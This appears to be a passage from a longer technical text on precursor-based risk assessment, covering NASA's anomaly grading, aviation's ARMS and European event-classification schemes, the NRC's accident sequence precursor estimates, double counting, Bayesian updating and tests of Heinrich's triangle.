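If engineers thought that one worn seal in ten would cause a dangerous leak, and that one dangerous leak in fifty would destroy the vehicle, they would estimate a one in 500 chance that a worn seal destroys the vehicle. NASA's teams instead place each of these probabilities in a category and never write down a specific number.

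Engineers can easily talk themselves into a low rating, so the teams adopted rules of evidence. They required at least two types of evidence to call an outcome unlikely. They accepted operating experience as proof that something could happen, but not as evidence that it wouldn't, because a string of safe flights had helped to make the foam strikes before Columbia look normal. In a few cases participants argued that a risk must be low because nobody had written a hazard analysis for it. Maggio and colleagues point out that a missing analysis may mean that nobody has appreciated the danger.

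The facilitator accepted only evidence that someone could produce and check during the meeting, and the team recorded the quality of that evidence next to the rating. Poor evidence could push an anomaly toward further analysis, and the team could regrade the anomaly if someone later found the missing data. Leaning toward further analysis when evidence is poor is a sensible default for an organization worried about what it has overlooked, but it also favors people who keep better records.

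The possible grades were no further action, "observation and trending" (watching for repeats) and "risk modeling", meaning a detailed analysis with the shuttle's accident model. In the first session, the team took one anomaly as far as risk modeling. The team found that the accident model left out the scenario because modelers had earlier judged it too improbable to include, and recommended reconsidering that decision.

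### The shuttle's heat shield

NASA's handbook illustrates precursors with photographs of a shuttle's damaged heat shield after an earlier flight, STS-45. The working sessions also covered anomalies of this type, which show how the method works on a hard case.

Suppose debris chips a heat-shield tile during launch. The team cannot screen out the event under its rules, because the shuttle has no second heat shield. The mechanism is an impact, so the team generalizes to larger debris or a more exposed spot. The failure condition is damage that threatens the structure behind the tile, and the severe consequence is burn-through, in which hot gas penetrates the vehicle during reentry.

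In the second session, in March 2008, the team assigned anomalies of this type to risk modeling. A year later, another team assigned many of them to observation and trending, although the potential damage was no smaller. Between the sessions, NASA had gained confidence in new procedures for inspecting and repairing the shield in orbit, so the participants thought serious damage was much less likely to end in burn-through. This lowered the second index.

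Among anomalies and generalizations that survived screening, the share sent to risk modeling fell from 20% to 5%, partly for this reason. The change led to a debate about how much credit a fix deserves before there is evidence that it works. NRC analysts faced the same question about the portable equipment at Duane Arnold, but they could rerun their model without it. NASA's change of grade did not measure how much safety depended on the repair procedure. Still, the method left these anomalies on a watch list, so later damage would at least prompt another look.

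### What aviation's reporting systems can count

NASA's teams could spend days on the anomalies from a few flights. Airlines generate far too many events for that, so aviation needs a quicker way to score them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes guidance on one scoring method, *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). It lists the usual inputs, which include mandatory and confidential reports, recorded flight data and audits of ordinary flights, and these differ in what they can be used to count.

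The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports that pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write in their own words. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a hazard is at best a lower bound on the number of events, and it cannot be used to calculate a rate per flight.

Many American airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs for their own employees. A committee from the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually the employees' union reviews each report and agrees on a response. An airline knows how many flights it operated, so it can calculate reports per flight. But that rate depends on both how often events happen and how willing employees are to admit them.

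Flight-data monitoring avoids this problem. Software scans the recorders of routine flights for moments when an aircraft exceeded a preset limit, such as descending too fast close to the ground. It covers flights with and without such events, so analysts have both the events and the exposure. It misses any hazard for which nobody has set a limit, and the recorder data don't show why the crew flew that way.

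A made-up airline shows why it matters whether a count comes from flight software or from pilot reports. The airline operates 200,000 flights a year, and its software finds 40 that came in below the safe height. Pilots report 12 of these. The true rate is one in 5,000 flights, but the reports alone give a rate of about one in 17,000. The next year the software again finds 40, but pilots report 24 because the airline has encouraged reporting. The reports have doubled although the flying is no more dangerous. The airline still needs the reports, because they may reveal that a confusing chart caused most of the low approaches.

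Audits instead sample normal flights. Trained observers ride in the cockpit and record the threats and errors they see, so the airline knows how many flights they watched. Pilots may fly more carefully when observed, and a few hundred flights are unlikely to include a rare event.

The FAA pools much of this information in its Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program. By combining airlines' reports and flight data with the agency's own records, analysts can see patterns that no single airline would notice and estimate rates for a route or an airport. Counting events does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Records of helicopters and airliners passing close together near Washington already existed when two aircraft collided there in January 2025.

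### Setting the credible accident against the remaining barriers

An airline has to decide how seriously to take each reported event, and the outcome is a poor guide. Two crews can make the same mistake, and one may land safely because a warning sounded. Slides from ICAO (2022) on classifying incidents quote a note to the international rules on accident investigation, according to which an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result".

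A working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) designed its Event Risk Classification around this idea. An analyst judges what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had become an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were.

Nisula (2010) illustrates the barriers with a fire on board. A ban on smoking in the lavatory should prevent the fire, a smoke detector should reveal it and an extinguisher should put it out. Non-toxic cabin materials limit the harm if all of these fail. A fire that burns undetected until a passenger smells smoke is much closer to disaster than one that sets off the detector while the extinguisher is still available.

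Because the event has already happened, the analyst does not estimate how often such events happen. NRC analysts likewise set the frequency of an initiating event to 1 when they score it. ICAO's guidance treats avoiding this estimate as the method's main advantage, because people are poor at guessing frequencies. Judging the barriers is still somewhat subjective, but ICAO considers the method far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, where users guess both likelihood and severity.

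The answers lead to a cell in a grid. The ARMS Working Group's *ARMS Methodology* (2008), an early draft, had these values:

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Major | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Minor | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hypothetical airliner with 150 seats descends too early in cloud, as TWA Flight 514 did in 1974. A ground proximity warning sounds, and the crew climbs away from a ridge. The credible accident is a catastrophic collision with the ground. An analyst who thinks little except the warning prevented the collision would call the barriers minimal and score the event 300. A colleague who trusts the warning system more might call them limited and score it 100.

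Each step to the right roughly triples the score, but accident statistics don't determine that factor. The working group later replaced this grid with one with scores from 1 to 2,500. ICAO notes that airlines may change both the values and the boundaries of the green, yellow and red bands, so the same score can mean different things at two airlines.

An airline can add up the scores of many events to see whether the total is rising. But Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, stresses that a score covers one event and leaves out the risk from all similar events. To assess that wider risk, the working group created a separate method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment, in which analysts multiply four factors: the frequency of the triggering event, the chance that the crew fails to avoid a dangerous state, the chance that the crew fails to recover from it, and the severity of the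 resulting losses.

If crews began a descent too early once in 100,000 flights, failed to notice one time in ten, and then failed to recover one time in a hundred, the airline would expect one collision in 100 million flights. This calculation is an event tree with rough numbers, and it requires the exposure data that the event score leaves out.

ICAO also lists weaknesses. Someone has to write down the barriers for the particular operation before anyone can score an event, and an AI developer who wanted to copy the grid would face this obstacle first. The method treats accidents as linear chains of events, but many safety researchers think they arise from interactions across a whole system. Its designers had only aviation in mind, nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and the working group no longer meets.

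### Scoring one event in the European scheme

European regulators wanted a scale that every country would apply in the same way, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) set out the European Risk Classification Scheme, which took effect in January 2021. The scheme gives each event a letter for severity and a digit for how close it came to an accident.

The analyst finds the letter by first choosing the most likely type of accident from ten "key risk areas", such as airborne collision, runway excursion or terrain collision. The size of the aircraft and the area around it then determine how many people could have died. The early descent in our example could have led to a terrain collision with more than 100 deaths, so it is rated X, the highest severity. Some types of accident have a maximum letter. A runway excursion, for example, cannot be rated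 above S, the next letter down, however large the aircraft.

To get the digit, the analyst adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of the later barriers that would still have been available. Earlier barriers are not counted because the event had already got past them.

| Barrier | Weight | Early descent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
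| Planning | 2 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| Rules and procedures | 3 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| Crew awareness and action | 2 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| Warning systems | 3 | Stopped the event | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to fail | 0 |

An eighth barrier applies only to low-energy accidents, such as damage on the ground. The total here is 4. The regulation converts totals of 3 or 4 into a digit of 2, so the event scores X2. That score is in the red band, for the highest risks, and has a numerical value of 10,000.

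Another analyst could reasonably disagree about the last row. The aircraft might have cleared the ridge by chance, and the scheme counts luck as a barrier. If the analyst assumes that this barrier remained, the total becomes 5 and the digit becomes 3. That one assumption makes the event an X3, moves it into the yellow band and cuts its value to 1,000, a tenth of the earlier figure. The scheme also gives a barrier full weight whether investigators know or merely assume that it remained. NASA's teams would have recorded that the evidence was weak and might have sent the event for further study because of it.

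The grids also differ in the accident they start from. ARMS analysts look for the most credible outcome, while European authorities must choose the worst likely one. An airliner that rolls slowly off a taxiway might therefore score lower with its own airline than with the regulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) includes a procedure for converting ARMS scores into European ones, so that organizations using the older grid can still contribute. The converted scores are less detailed, because the ARMS grid has only four levels of barrier strength and the European scale has ten.

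### What a rank leaves out

| | NRC precursor program | NASA method | ARMS and European scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Event reports, inspection findings and a model of the plant | Anomaly reports and studies of their causes | Reports, flight data and a list of barriers |
| Output | Probability of core damage | Grade that determines the next step | Score and color band |
| Main judgments | How to change the model and what credit to give the crew | Mechanism, worse versions and two likelihood ratings | Credible accident and remaining barriers |
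| Use of exposure | Duration of a fault enters the score | Not needed for the grade, but needed for trends | Not needed for the score, but needed for rates |

An NRC analysis can take months, while a trained analyst who has the facts can in minutes rank an event by placing it in a grid. A rough ranking is probably good enough for choosing which of several thousand reports to investigate this week.

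But events with the same rank can differ greatly in risk. When the generators fail in the two-barrier plant, core damage is ten times as likely with a pump that fails half the time as with one that fails one time in twenty. An analyst using a grid would record one remaining barrier in both cases. The European scheme would also give that barrier the same weight in both, as long as the analyst believed that it remained.

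The European numbers imply probabilities. X0, an actual catastrophe, has a value of 1,000,000, and each further digit divides the value by ten, so an X2 event counts as a hundredth of a catastrophe and an X3 event as a thousandth. Since about two points of barrier weight raise the digit by one, a warning system with three points would fail about once in 32 times, and late recovery with one point about once in three. The Commission offers the values as a way to combine events and does not call them probabilities. The regulation contains no accident data to support the weights.

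Adding the weights also amounts to multiplying these failure probabilities as if the barriers failed independently. But a faulty altitude reading could mislead both the warning system and the crew, causing both barriers to fail together. An analyst who knew about the link could mark both as failed, but the weights can't account for a link that is only possible. In an accident model, analysts can give the shared cause its own probability.

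These assumptions matter most when authorities add up the scores. The Commission intends the totals to show which types of accident pose the most risk. One X2 event counts as much as ten X3 events or a hundred X4 events, so the ranking of accident types depends on the tenfold steps. If the true step were threefold, frequent mild events would add much more to the totals. A total can also rise simply because airlines fly more or report more events.

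A probability makes this kind of error detectable because it implies a number of accidents. If one in a hundred events of a certain type is expected to end in disaster, several hundred without one would show that the estimate was too high. A red cell doesn't imply any number of accidents, so accident records can't prove it wrong.

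## From scored precursors to an accident frequency

Analysts can add up the scores of many events and turn the total into an accident frequency. If twenty events each had a one-in-twenty chance of ending in core damage, about one accident should have followed from the set. Dividing the sum by the exposure gives the simplest precursor-based estimate:

accident frequency ≈ sum of conditional accident probabilities ÷ exposure

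Suppose a fleet of the hypothetical two-barrier plants runs for 3,000 plant-years. The generators fail during three losses of outside power, and the pump prevents core damage each time. Each event scores 0.05, so the sum is 0.15 and the estimate is 0.15/3,000, or 5×10^-5 a year, which matches the event tree. Such a fleet has an 86% chance of no core damage in that time. With no core damage, an analyst who could only count accidents would conclude only that the rate was probably below 3/3,000, or 10^-3 a year.

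The estimate needs either a full count of events or a partial count and the fraction of events it covers. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a risk analysis of anesthesia that used anonymous reports from Australian anesthesiologists, including 80 of disconnected breathing circuits. Her group assumed these were 10% of the true number and estimated the chance of a disconnection at 7.2×10^-4 per operation. If anesthesiologists had reported only 5%, the chance would be twice as high, and no one could detect the error from the reports alone.

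The choice of precursor also affects the estimate. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student estimated that faulty heat-shield tiles would destroy a space shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, partly because technicians had found some very poorly bonded tiles. NASA thought this was too high and hired a contractor, who counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate returned to about one in 1,000. Paté-Cornell concludes that the contractor chose the wrong precursor. She is probably right, since an estimate that triples when two tiles fall off rests on too few events. Weak bonds are more common than lost tiles, but an analyst who counts them has to judge how often a weak bond gives way.

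### The 1982 estimate

Minarick and Kukielka were the first to apply this method on a large scale, to events from 1969 to 1979. They scored 169 precursors from 432 reactor-years and estimated between 1.7×10^-3 and 4.5×10^-3 severe core damage accidents per reactor-year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one accident every two to six years.

Risk assessments of the time gave much lower figures. WASH-1400 had put the frequency of a core melt at about 5×10^-5 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times lower than the precursor estimate. Minarick and Kukielka plotted their result above the estimates from that study, a German risk study and an industry task force. In July 1982 Novak, an NRC official, sent their report to the board hearing a licensing appeal over the Rancho Seco plant in California. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, Novak called the report's estimate "much higher than past studies" and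 added that it was not an NRC position.

Three events supplied most of the total. Three Mile Island scored 1.0 because its core was damaged. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, which let a steam generator boil dry, scored 0.25. Simply adding the 26 highest scores gives about 1.9, or 4.4×10^-3 per reactor-year, which is close to the top of the published range.

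The bottom of the range includes a rough allowance for counting the same accident more than once. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues at SAI, the contractor that employed both Minarick and Kukielka, reviewed the study in 1983. Their *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* states that including Three Mile Island makes the estimate at least 1/432, or 2.3×10^-3. The published lower figure is below that, so the allowance apparently reduced even Three Mile Island's own contribution. Sattison later gave the study's estimate as a single number, 2.3×10^-3, which is what an analyst would get by counting that one accident and ignoring every precursor.

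In the preface, the director of the Oak Ridge center that produced the study attributed about half of the estimate to Three Mile Island. Based on a simple check, he thought the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

Some NRC staff also doubted the method. In January, Bernero (1982) told senior colleagues in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Draft Report* that someone had asked whether the calculation should use absolute or conditional probabilities. An absolute probability includes the chance that the initiating event happens. Conditional probabilities are right for this calculation because dividing the number of events by the exposure already gives their frequency. Multiplying each score for the two-barrier plant by the 0.1 yearly chance of losing outside power would make the estimate ten times too low.

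The scores were a more serious problem. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, rescored most of the 52 highest-ranked precursors, often using information missing from the event reports. Basin and colleagues printed the two sets of scores side by side, and INPO's were lower in all but one case. The gap for the Browns Ferry fire came from three judgments.

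| Browns Ferry fire: chance of losing | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| The means of lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Resulting score | 0.39 | Below 0.0036 |

Apart from Three Mile Island, the study's 52 top scores add up to about 0.92, or 2×10^-3 per reactor-year. INPO's replacements add up to about 0.03, or 7×10^-5 per reactor-year, close to the figure in WASH-1400. The two frequencies differ by a factor of about thirty because INPO judged the remaining barriers differently from Minarick and Kukielka for the same events. The accident at Three Mile Island is some evidence against INPO's scores, because the industry was very unlucky to have it if the near misses of those years together carried only a 3% chance of core damage. But one accident isn't enough to show whose scores were right, and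 Minarick and Kukielka used crude models that covered whole types of plant.

Basin and colleagues accepted the study's ranking of events but did not treat its total as a forecast. Plants had repaired many of the faults behind the scores, so the conditions of the 1970s no longer applied. Novak estimated that changes the NRC had already ordered should remove about 85% of the risk. That would leave roughly 3×10^-4 to 7×10^-4 per reactor-year, still several times the figure in WASH-1400.

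### Counting the same accident twice

The two-barrier plant, whose true accident frequency is 5×10^-5 a year, illustrates the counting problem. Suppose an analyst scores every loss of power as NRC analysts would. Over a long period, the contributions are as follows.

| What happens after the loss of outside power | Frequency per year | Score | Frequency × score | Share of true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
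| Generators start | 0.099 | 0.0005 | 4.95×10^-5 | 0.99 |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.00095 | 0.05 | 4.75×10^-5 | 0.95 |
| Generators fail, pump fails | 0.00005 | 1 | 5×10^-5 | 1.00 |

The events that did not end in an accident add up to 1.94 times the true frequency. Including the accidents raises the sum to 2.94 times the true frequency.

The sum is too high because the score for each loss of power already includes the whole chance of core damage. Scoring only the losses of power, at 0.0005 each, gives 0.1 × 0.0005, or exactly 5×10^-5. The 0.0005 includes accidents in which the generator fails, so an analyst who also scores the generator failure at 0.05 counts those accidents twice. If a plant has k reliable barriers in a row, the scores of its near misses alone add up to almost k times the true frequency.

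The remedy is to score each sequence at one stage only. If the analyst scores only the events in which the generators failed and the pump worked, the sum is 0.95 times the true frequency. The missing 5% comes from the cases in which the pump failed too. Scoring those cases at 0.05, as if the pump's outcome were still unknown, makes the estimate exact. Scoring them at 1, because core damage followed, raises it to 1.95 times the true frequency.

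Three Mile Island raises the same issue. INPO objected that Minarick and Kukielka had added an actual failure to the probabilities of failures that never happened. The arithmetic supports INPO, since accidents and near misses each give a separate estimate of the same frequency, and adding the two roughly doubles it. In the 1982 study, the near misses contributed about 2.1×10^-3 per reactor-year and the accident 2.3×10^-3. Basin and colleagues suggested treating only part of the Three Mile Island sequence as given and the rest as failures that might not have occurred, which is equivalent to scoring the double failure at 0.05.

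Scoring precursors later in the accident sequence replaces some of the model's assumptions with observations, but leaves fewer events to count. In 1,000 plant-years the two-barrier plant loses power about 100 times, so the number of losses is uncertain by only about 10%, but an analyst who scores every loss has to take both barrier probabilities from the accident model. The generators fail during about one of those losses. An analyst who scores only these failures needs the model just for the pump's failure probability, but has only about one event to work with.

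Actual precursors start from many kinds of initiating events and stop at different stages, so no single factor can correct the sum. The NRC's threshold reduces the problem by dropping the mildest events. Several researchers proposed estimators to replace the plain sum, among them Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens at Delft University of Technology, who had studied whether chemical companies could use the precursor method. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared several of these proposals by simulation. Nobody knows the true accident rate for actual reactors, but in a simulation the researcher sets it and can measure each estimator's error.

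Correcting for double counting does not fix a wrong accident model. With the flood that disables both machines, the pump fails in 24% of generator failures. An analyst whose model omits the flood still scores each generator failure at 0.05, and so estimates about a fifth of the true accident frequency. Bier and Yi (1995), in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, developed a way to estimate such dependencies from the precursors.

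### The NRC's precursor index

The NRC's next precursor study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), analyzed 58 events from 1980 and 1981, using a method revised after comments on the earlier report. According to Sattison, the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell to 1.6×10^-4 per reactor-year, at least ten times lower than before. Part of the drop occurred because plants had added protective equipment and some systems had become more reliable. Much of the rest must be due to the new method and the absence of an accident that scored 1.0.

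The reports for 1984 to 1986 listed only how many precursors fell into each range of scores and gave no average frequency. Sattison warns against inferring trends in risk from the reports, because the selection rules and models changed so often.

The agency now publishes a yearly Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) index. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes it as the cumulative plant-average risk from precursors in a year. The NRC adds up the risk from all the precursors and averages it over the plants, much as in the simple estimator. A degraded condition adds to the index for as long as it lasts, so a fault that goes undiscovered for years affects the index for those years as well as the year of discovery.

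The 2025 report shows the index only as a chart, but its size can be calculated from other published figures. The Duane Arnold storm, which scored 8×10^-4, and another event, which scored between 10^-4 and 10^-3, accounted for about 65% of the risk in 2015–2024. The scores of all the decade's precursors therefore add up to between 1.4×10^-3 and 2.8×10^-3. The United States had about 95 reactors in those years, or about 950 reactor-years, so the index averaged 1.5 to 3 in a million per reactor-year. The storm alone would have put the 2020 index above 8 in a million.

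The index is not an estimate of how often American reactors will melt down, because it includes only the added risk for degraded conditions and leaves out every event below the threshold. It also barely reflects very rare, very severe events. Suppose an extreme flood strikes a given reactor once in 10,000 years and has an even chance of destroying the core. It adds 5×10^-5 a year to the reactor's true accident frequency, many times the whole index. But there is only a 9% chance that such a flood strikes at least one American reactor in a given decade. In most decades, such floods don't affect the index at all, and in a decade when one occurs, the average jumps by about 5×10^-4.

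### How a near miss can raise or lower an estimate

Adding up scores also ignores what analysts knew beforehand. If, in ten years, a single two-barrier plant has one generator failure during a power loss, the estimate is 0.05/10, or 0.005 a year. That is a hundred times the figure from the event tree, and hardly any engineer would believe it.

In Bayesian updating, the analyst starts with a prior, which is an estimate and its uncertainty before the new evidence. The analyst then combines the prior with that evidence to calculate a posterior, the updated estimate. Two standard distributions keep the arithmetic simple.

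- For the rate of initiating events, a Gamma(α, β) prior is worth α earlier events in β earlier years, and its mean is α/β. After k new events in T years it becomes Gamma(α + k, β + T).
- For the chance that a barrier fails, a Beta(a, b) prior is worth a earlier failures and b earlier successes, and its mean is a/(a + b). After f new failures and s new successes it becomes Beta(a + f, b + s).

If the rate and the barrier are independent, the estimated accident frequency is the product of the two means.

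Suppose an operation has one barrier, whose failure probability has a Beta(1, 9) prior with a mean of 0.1. In the next ten years one initiating event occurs, and the barrier stops it. The mean failure probability falls to 1/11, or about 0.091. The effect on the estimated accident frequency depends on the prior for the rate of initiating events.

| Prior for the rate | Accident frequency before | After ten years with one stopped event | After ten years with no event |
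|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 20 years), mean 0.05 | 0.0050 | 2/30 × 1/11 = 0.0061 | 1/30 × 1/10 = 0.0033 |
| Gamma(10, 20 years), mean 0.5 | 0.050 | 11/30 × 1/11 = 0.033 | 10/30 × 1/10 = 0.033 |

An analyst with the Gamma(1, 20) prior expected one event in twenty years and saw one in ten, so the estimated accident frequency rises from 0.0050 to 0.0061 a year even though the barrier worked. The same evidence lowers the estimate from 0.050 to 0.033 a year for an analyst with the Gamma(10, 20) prior, who expected five events in those ten years.

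The last column shows the effect of the near miss separately from that of the quiet years around it. With the Gamma(1, 20) prior, the near miss nearly doubles the estimate that an eventless decade would have given. With the Gamma(10, 20) prior, it changes nothing, and the whole fall comes from the four expected events that did not happen. In general, a stopped event multiplies the estimated rate by (α + 1)/α and the barrier's estimated failure probability by (a + b)/(a + b + 1), so it raises the estimated accident frequency only if a + b is greater than α.

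Compared with an eventless period, a near miss raises the estimated accident frequency if the analyst knew more about the barrier than about how often events occur, and lowers it if the reverse is true. With a Gamma(20, 40 years) prior, which has the same mean of 0.5 but more data behind it, an eventless decade gives an estimate of 0.040 accidents a year and a decade with one stopped event gives 0.038. The second estimate is lower because the analyst already knew how often events occur and mainly learned that the barrier held. The reassurance is modest, though, since a barrier with a Beta(1, 9) prior has to succeed ten times in a row to halve its estimated failure probability.

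A near miss in which one of several barriers fails usually raises the estimated accident frequency. Suppose the owner of the two-barrier plant starts with priors of Gamma(1, 10 years) for losses of power, Beta(1, 99) for the generators and Beta(1, 19) for the pump. These give the same 5×10^-5 a year as before. One loss of power in the next ten years is what the owner expected, so the rate stays at 0.1. If the generators start, the estimate falls slightly, to 4.95×10^-5. If they fail and the pump works, it rises to 9.4×10^-5, whereas the plain sum would have risen a hundredfold. The estimated failure probability almost doubles for the generators and falls by only 5% for the pump.

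In 1990 Vicki Bier, an industrial engineer, and Ali Mosleh, a reliability engineer, used a Bayesian framework to analyze what near misses imply for risk estimates. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian estimate of core damage frequency for the NRC's precursor program. Their approach avoids double counting if each observation enters the calculation once. For example, a loss of power counts once toward the rate of power losses, and each barrier it called on adds one success or one failure.

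The same events can also be counted twice in another way. In the 1982 study, Minarick and Kukielka used the precursors to estimate how often safety systems fail, then used those estimates to score the same precursors. A cluster of feedwater failures would then raise both the number of events and the score of each one. An analyst who builds a prior from an accident model has to check that the model's data do not already include the events that will be used to update the prior.

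The prior also strongly affects the estimate when events are few. Two engineers who start from 0.0050 and 0.050 will still disagree by a factor of five after seeing the same near miss. Their estimates will converge with enough data, and both can identify exactly which belief they disagree about, in this case the rate of initiating events. Adding up raw scores hides this kind of disagreement in the scores, as happened in the dispute over Browns Ferry.

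### Precursor estimates and actual core melts

American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. Multiplying each estimate by 4,000 gives the number of accidents it would have implied if conditions had stayed the same.

| Estimate | Frequency per reactor-year | Accidents implied in 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | 5×10^-5 | 0.2 |
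| Precursors of 1969–1979 | 1.7×10^-3 to 4.5×10^-3 | 7 to 18 |
| Precursors of 1980–1981 | 1.6×10^-4 | 0.6 |
| ASP index, 2015–2024 | About 2×10^-6 | 0.01 |

The accident record rules out only the estimate for the 1970s, at least as a forecast. Even at the low end of that estimate's range, the chance of no accident in 4,000 reactor-years would be about one in 900. Repairs after 1979 made the reactors safer, and double counting had made the 1982 estimate too high from the start, but the accident record cannot show how much each contributed to the gap. Zero accidents is easily consistent with the estimates in the other three rows, although these differ from one another by a factor of up to 80.

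At the frequency in WASH-1400, the 432 reactor-years of the 1970s had only a 2% chance of including a core melt. WASH-1400 therefore made Three Mile Island very surprising and the record of the following decades unsurprising, while the precursor estimate did the reverse. Of the three early figures, the estimate for 1980 and 1981 fits the later record best, since it made an accident about as likely as not.

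The worldwide record includes more accidents. After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four major core melts, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. They rounded the resulting rate of one per 3,600 reactor-years to one per 5,000 to be cautious. The result depends on what counts as an accident. Adding Three Mile Island gives one per 2,900. Then counting the three Fukushima melts as one accident, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors, gives about one per 4,800. Including partial melts at small early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

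With three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, the usual 90% interval for the accident frequency runs from about 6×10^-5 to 5×10^-4 per reactor-year. The precursor estimate for 1980 and 1981 falls inside this interval, and WASH-1400's falls just below it. The ASP index is about a thirtieth of the lower end, partly because American plants may be safer than the world average and partly because the index omits rare disasters like Fukushima. The match for 1980 and 1981 is encouraging but could be luck, because it compares two years of American reactors with sixty years of reactors worldwide.

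Analysts also disagree on how far one new accident should move such an estimate. Fukushima's three melted cores raised a simple worldwide count from two to five, a factor of 2.5. In 2014 the economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent, and used a model that gives recent years more weight than old ones. They found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten.

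All these counts ignore the near misses that happened alongside the accidents. The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 12 kilometers away, where one outside power line survived and crews laid kilometers of cable to restore cooling. A count of core melts treats Daini's four reactors as having operated safely. A precursor analyst would give each reactor a high score, and those scores would add to the evidence on how often a large tsunami defeats a plant's defenses.

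## How well precursors have foretold accidents

Adding up precursors gives a sensible estimate of accident frequency only if the precursors and the accident have the same causes. If they do, places with more precursors should have more accidents, and removing the causes of precursors should prevent accidents. Researchers have tested this in workplaces, shipping and airlines. Investigators have also searched the records after disasters to find out which warnings existed and why nobody acted on them.

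### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing the small events at the bottom. Heinrich's ratio can't be checked because nobody has found his original records.

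Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate Heinrich's claim that minor events outnumber severe ones in a regular pattern from his claim that both have similar causes. They looked for the pattern in 13 years of federal records from more than 25,000 American mines. They told the trade magazine ISHN, in *The safety triangle*, that it appeared when they measured severity by days of work lost, but not when they used the mine regulator's own severity categories. A follow-up paper, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), reported that a mine's less severe incidents can predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats.

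Neither result shows that the causes are the same, a question the researchers left for future work. A mine with poor supervision throughout might have more back strains and more fatal roof collapses. The strains would then predict the collapses, but a course on safe lifting would prevent only the strains.

National figures also suggest that many minor injuries have little to do with deaths. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the US rate of recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while the 5,190 deaths in 2016 were the most in eight years. The eight-year comparison is a little unfair because it starts in a recession, when fewer people were working. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6,331 deaths in 1993, so deaths fell 18% over the whole period. If they had fallen as fast as the injury rate, there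 would have been about 2,200 in 2016, or somewhat more allowing for a larger workforce. Some of the gap may be because employers recorded a smaller share of injuries.

The Campbell report recommended redesigning the accident triangle because it treats every minor incident as one that could have killed someone. That is true of a roof fall in an empty tunnel but not of a cut finger.

### Predicting serious accidents from minor ones

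The US Coast Guard keeps a database of marine incidents, most of them minor. In *Using near misses, artificial intelligence, and machine learning to predict maritime incidents*, Madsen, Dillon and Morris (2024) found that recent counts of minor incidents, or near misses, on a waterway helped predict serious casualties there. They built models for each combination of waterway type and vessel using random forests, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the models on data from 2007 to 2022 and tested them month by month on ten months of 2022. The predictions were 92% to 99.9% accurate, depending on the model.

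That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because serious casualties are rare. If they occur in 20 of every 1,000 forecasts, always predicting "no casualty" is right 98% of the time but catches none of them. A model that catches ten of the 20 and raises 30 false alarms is right only 96% of the time, but it would be much more useful to the Coast Guard. The useful figures are the share of casualties the model catches and the share of its alarms that are false. The finding that near-miss counts carry information is therefore better evidence for precursors than the accuracy figures are. The study also doesn't show that the Coast Guard can prevent casualties by preventing minor incidents.

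Airlines have too few fatal accidents for a test like this. *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* describes a model that uses reports of simple operational errors to predict serious losses of separation, in which two aircraft come much too close. The researchers could detect precursors of these events in the reports. But a serious loss of separation is itself a near accident, so the result links mild precursors to severe ones and doesn't show whether either predicts collisions.

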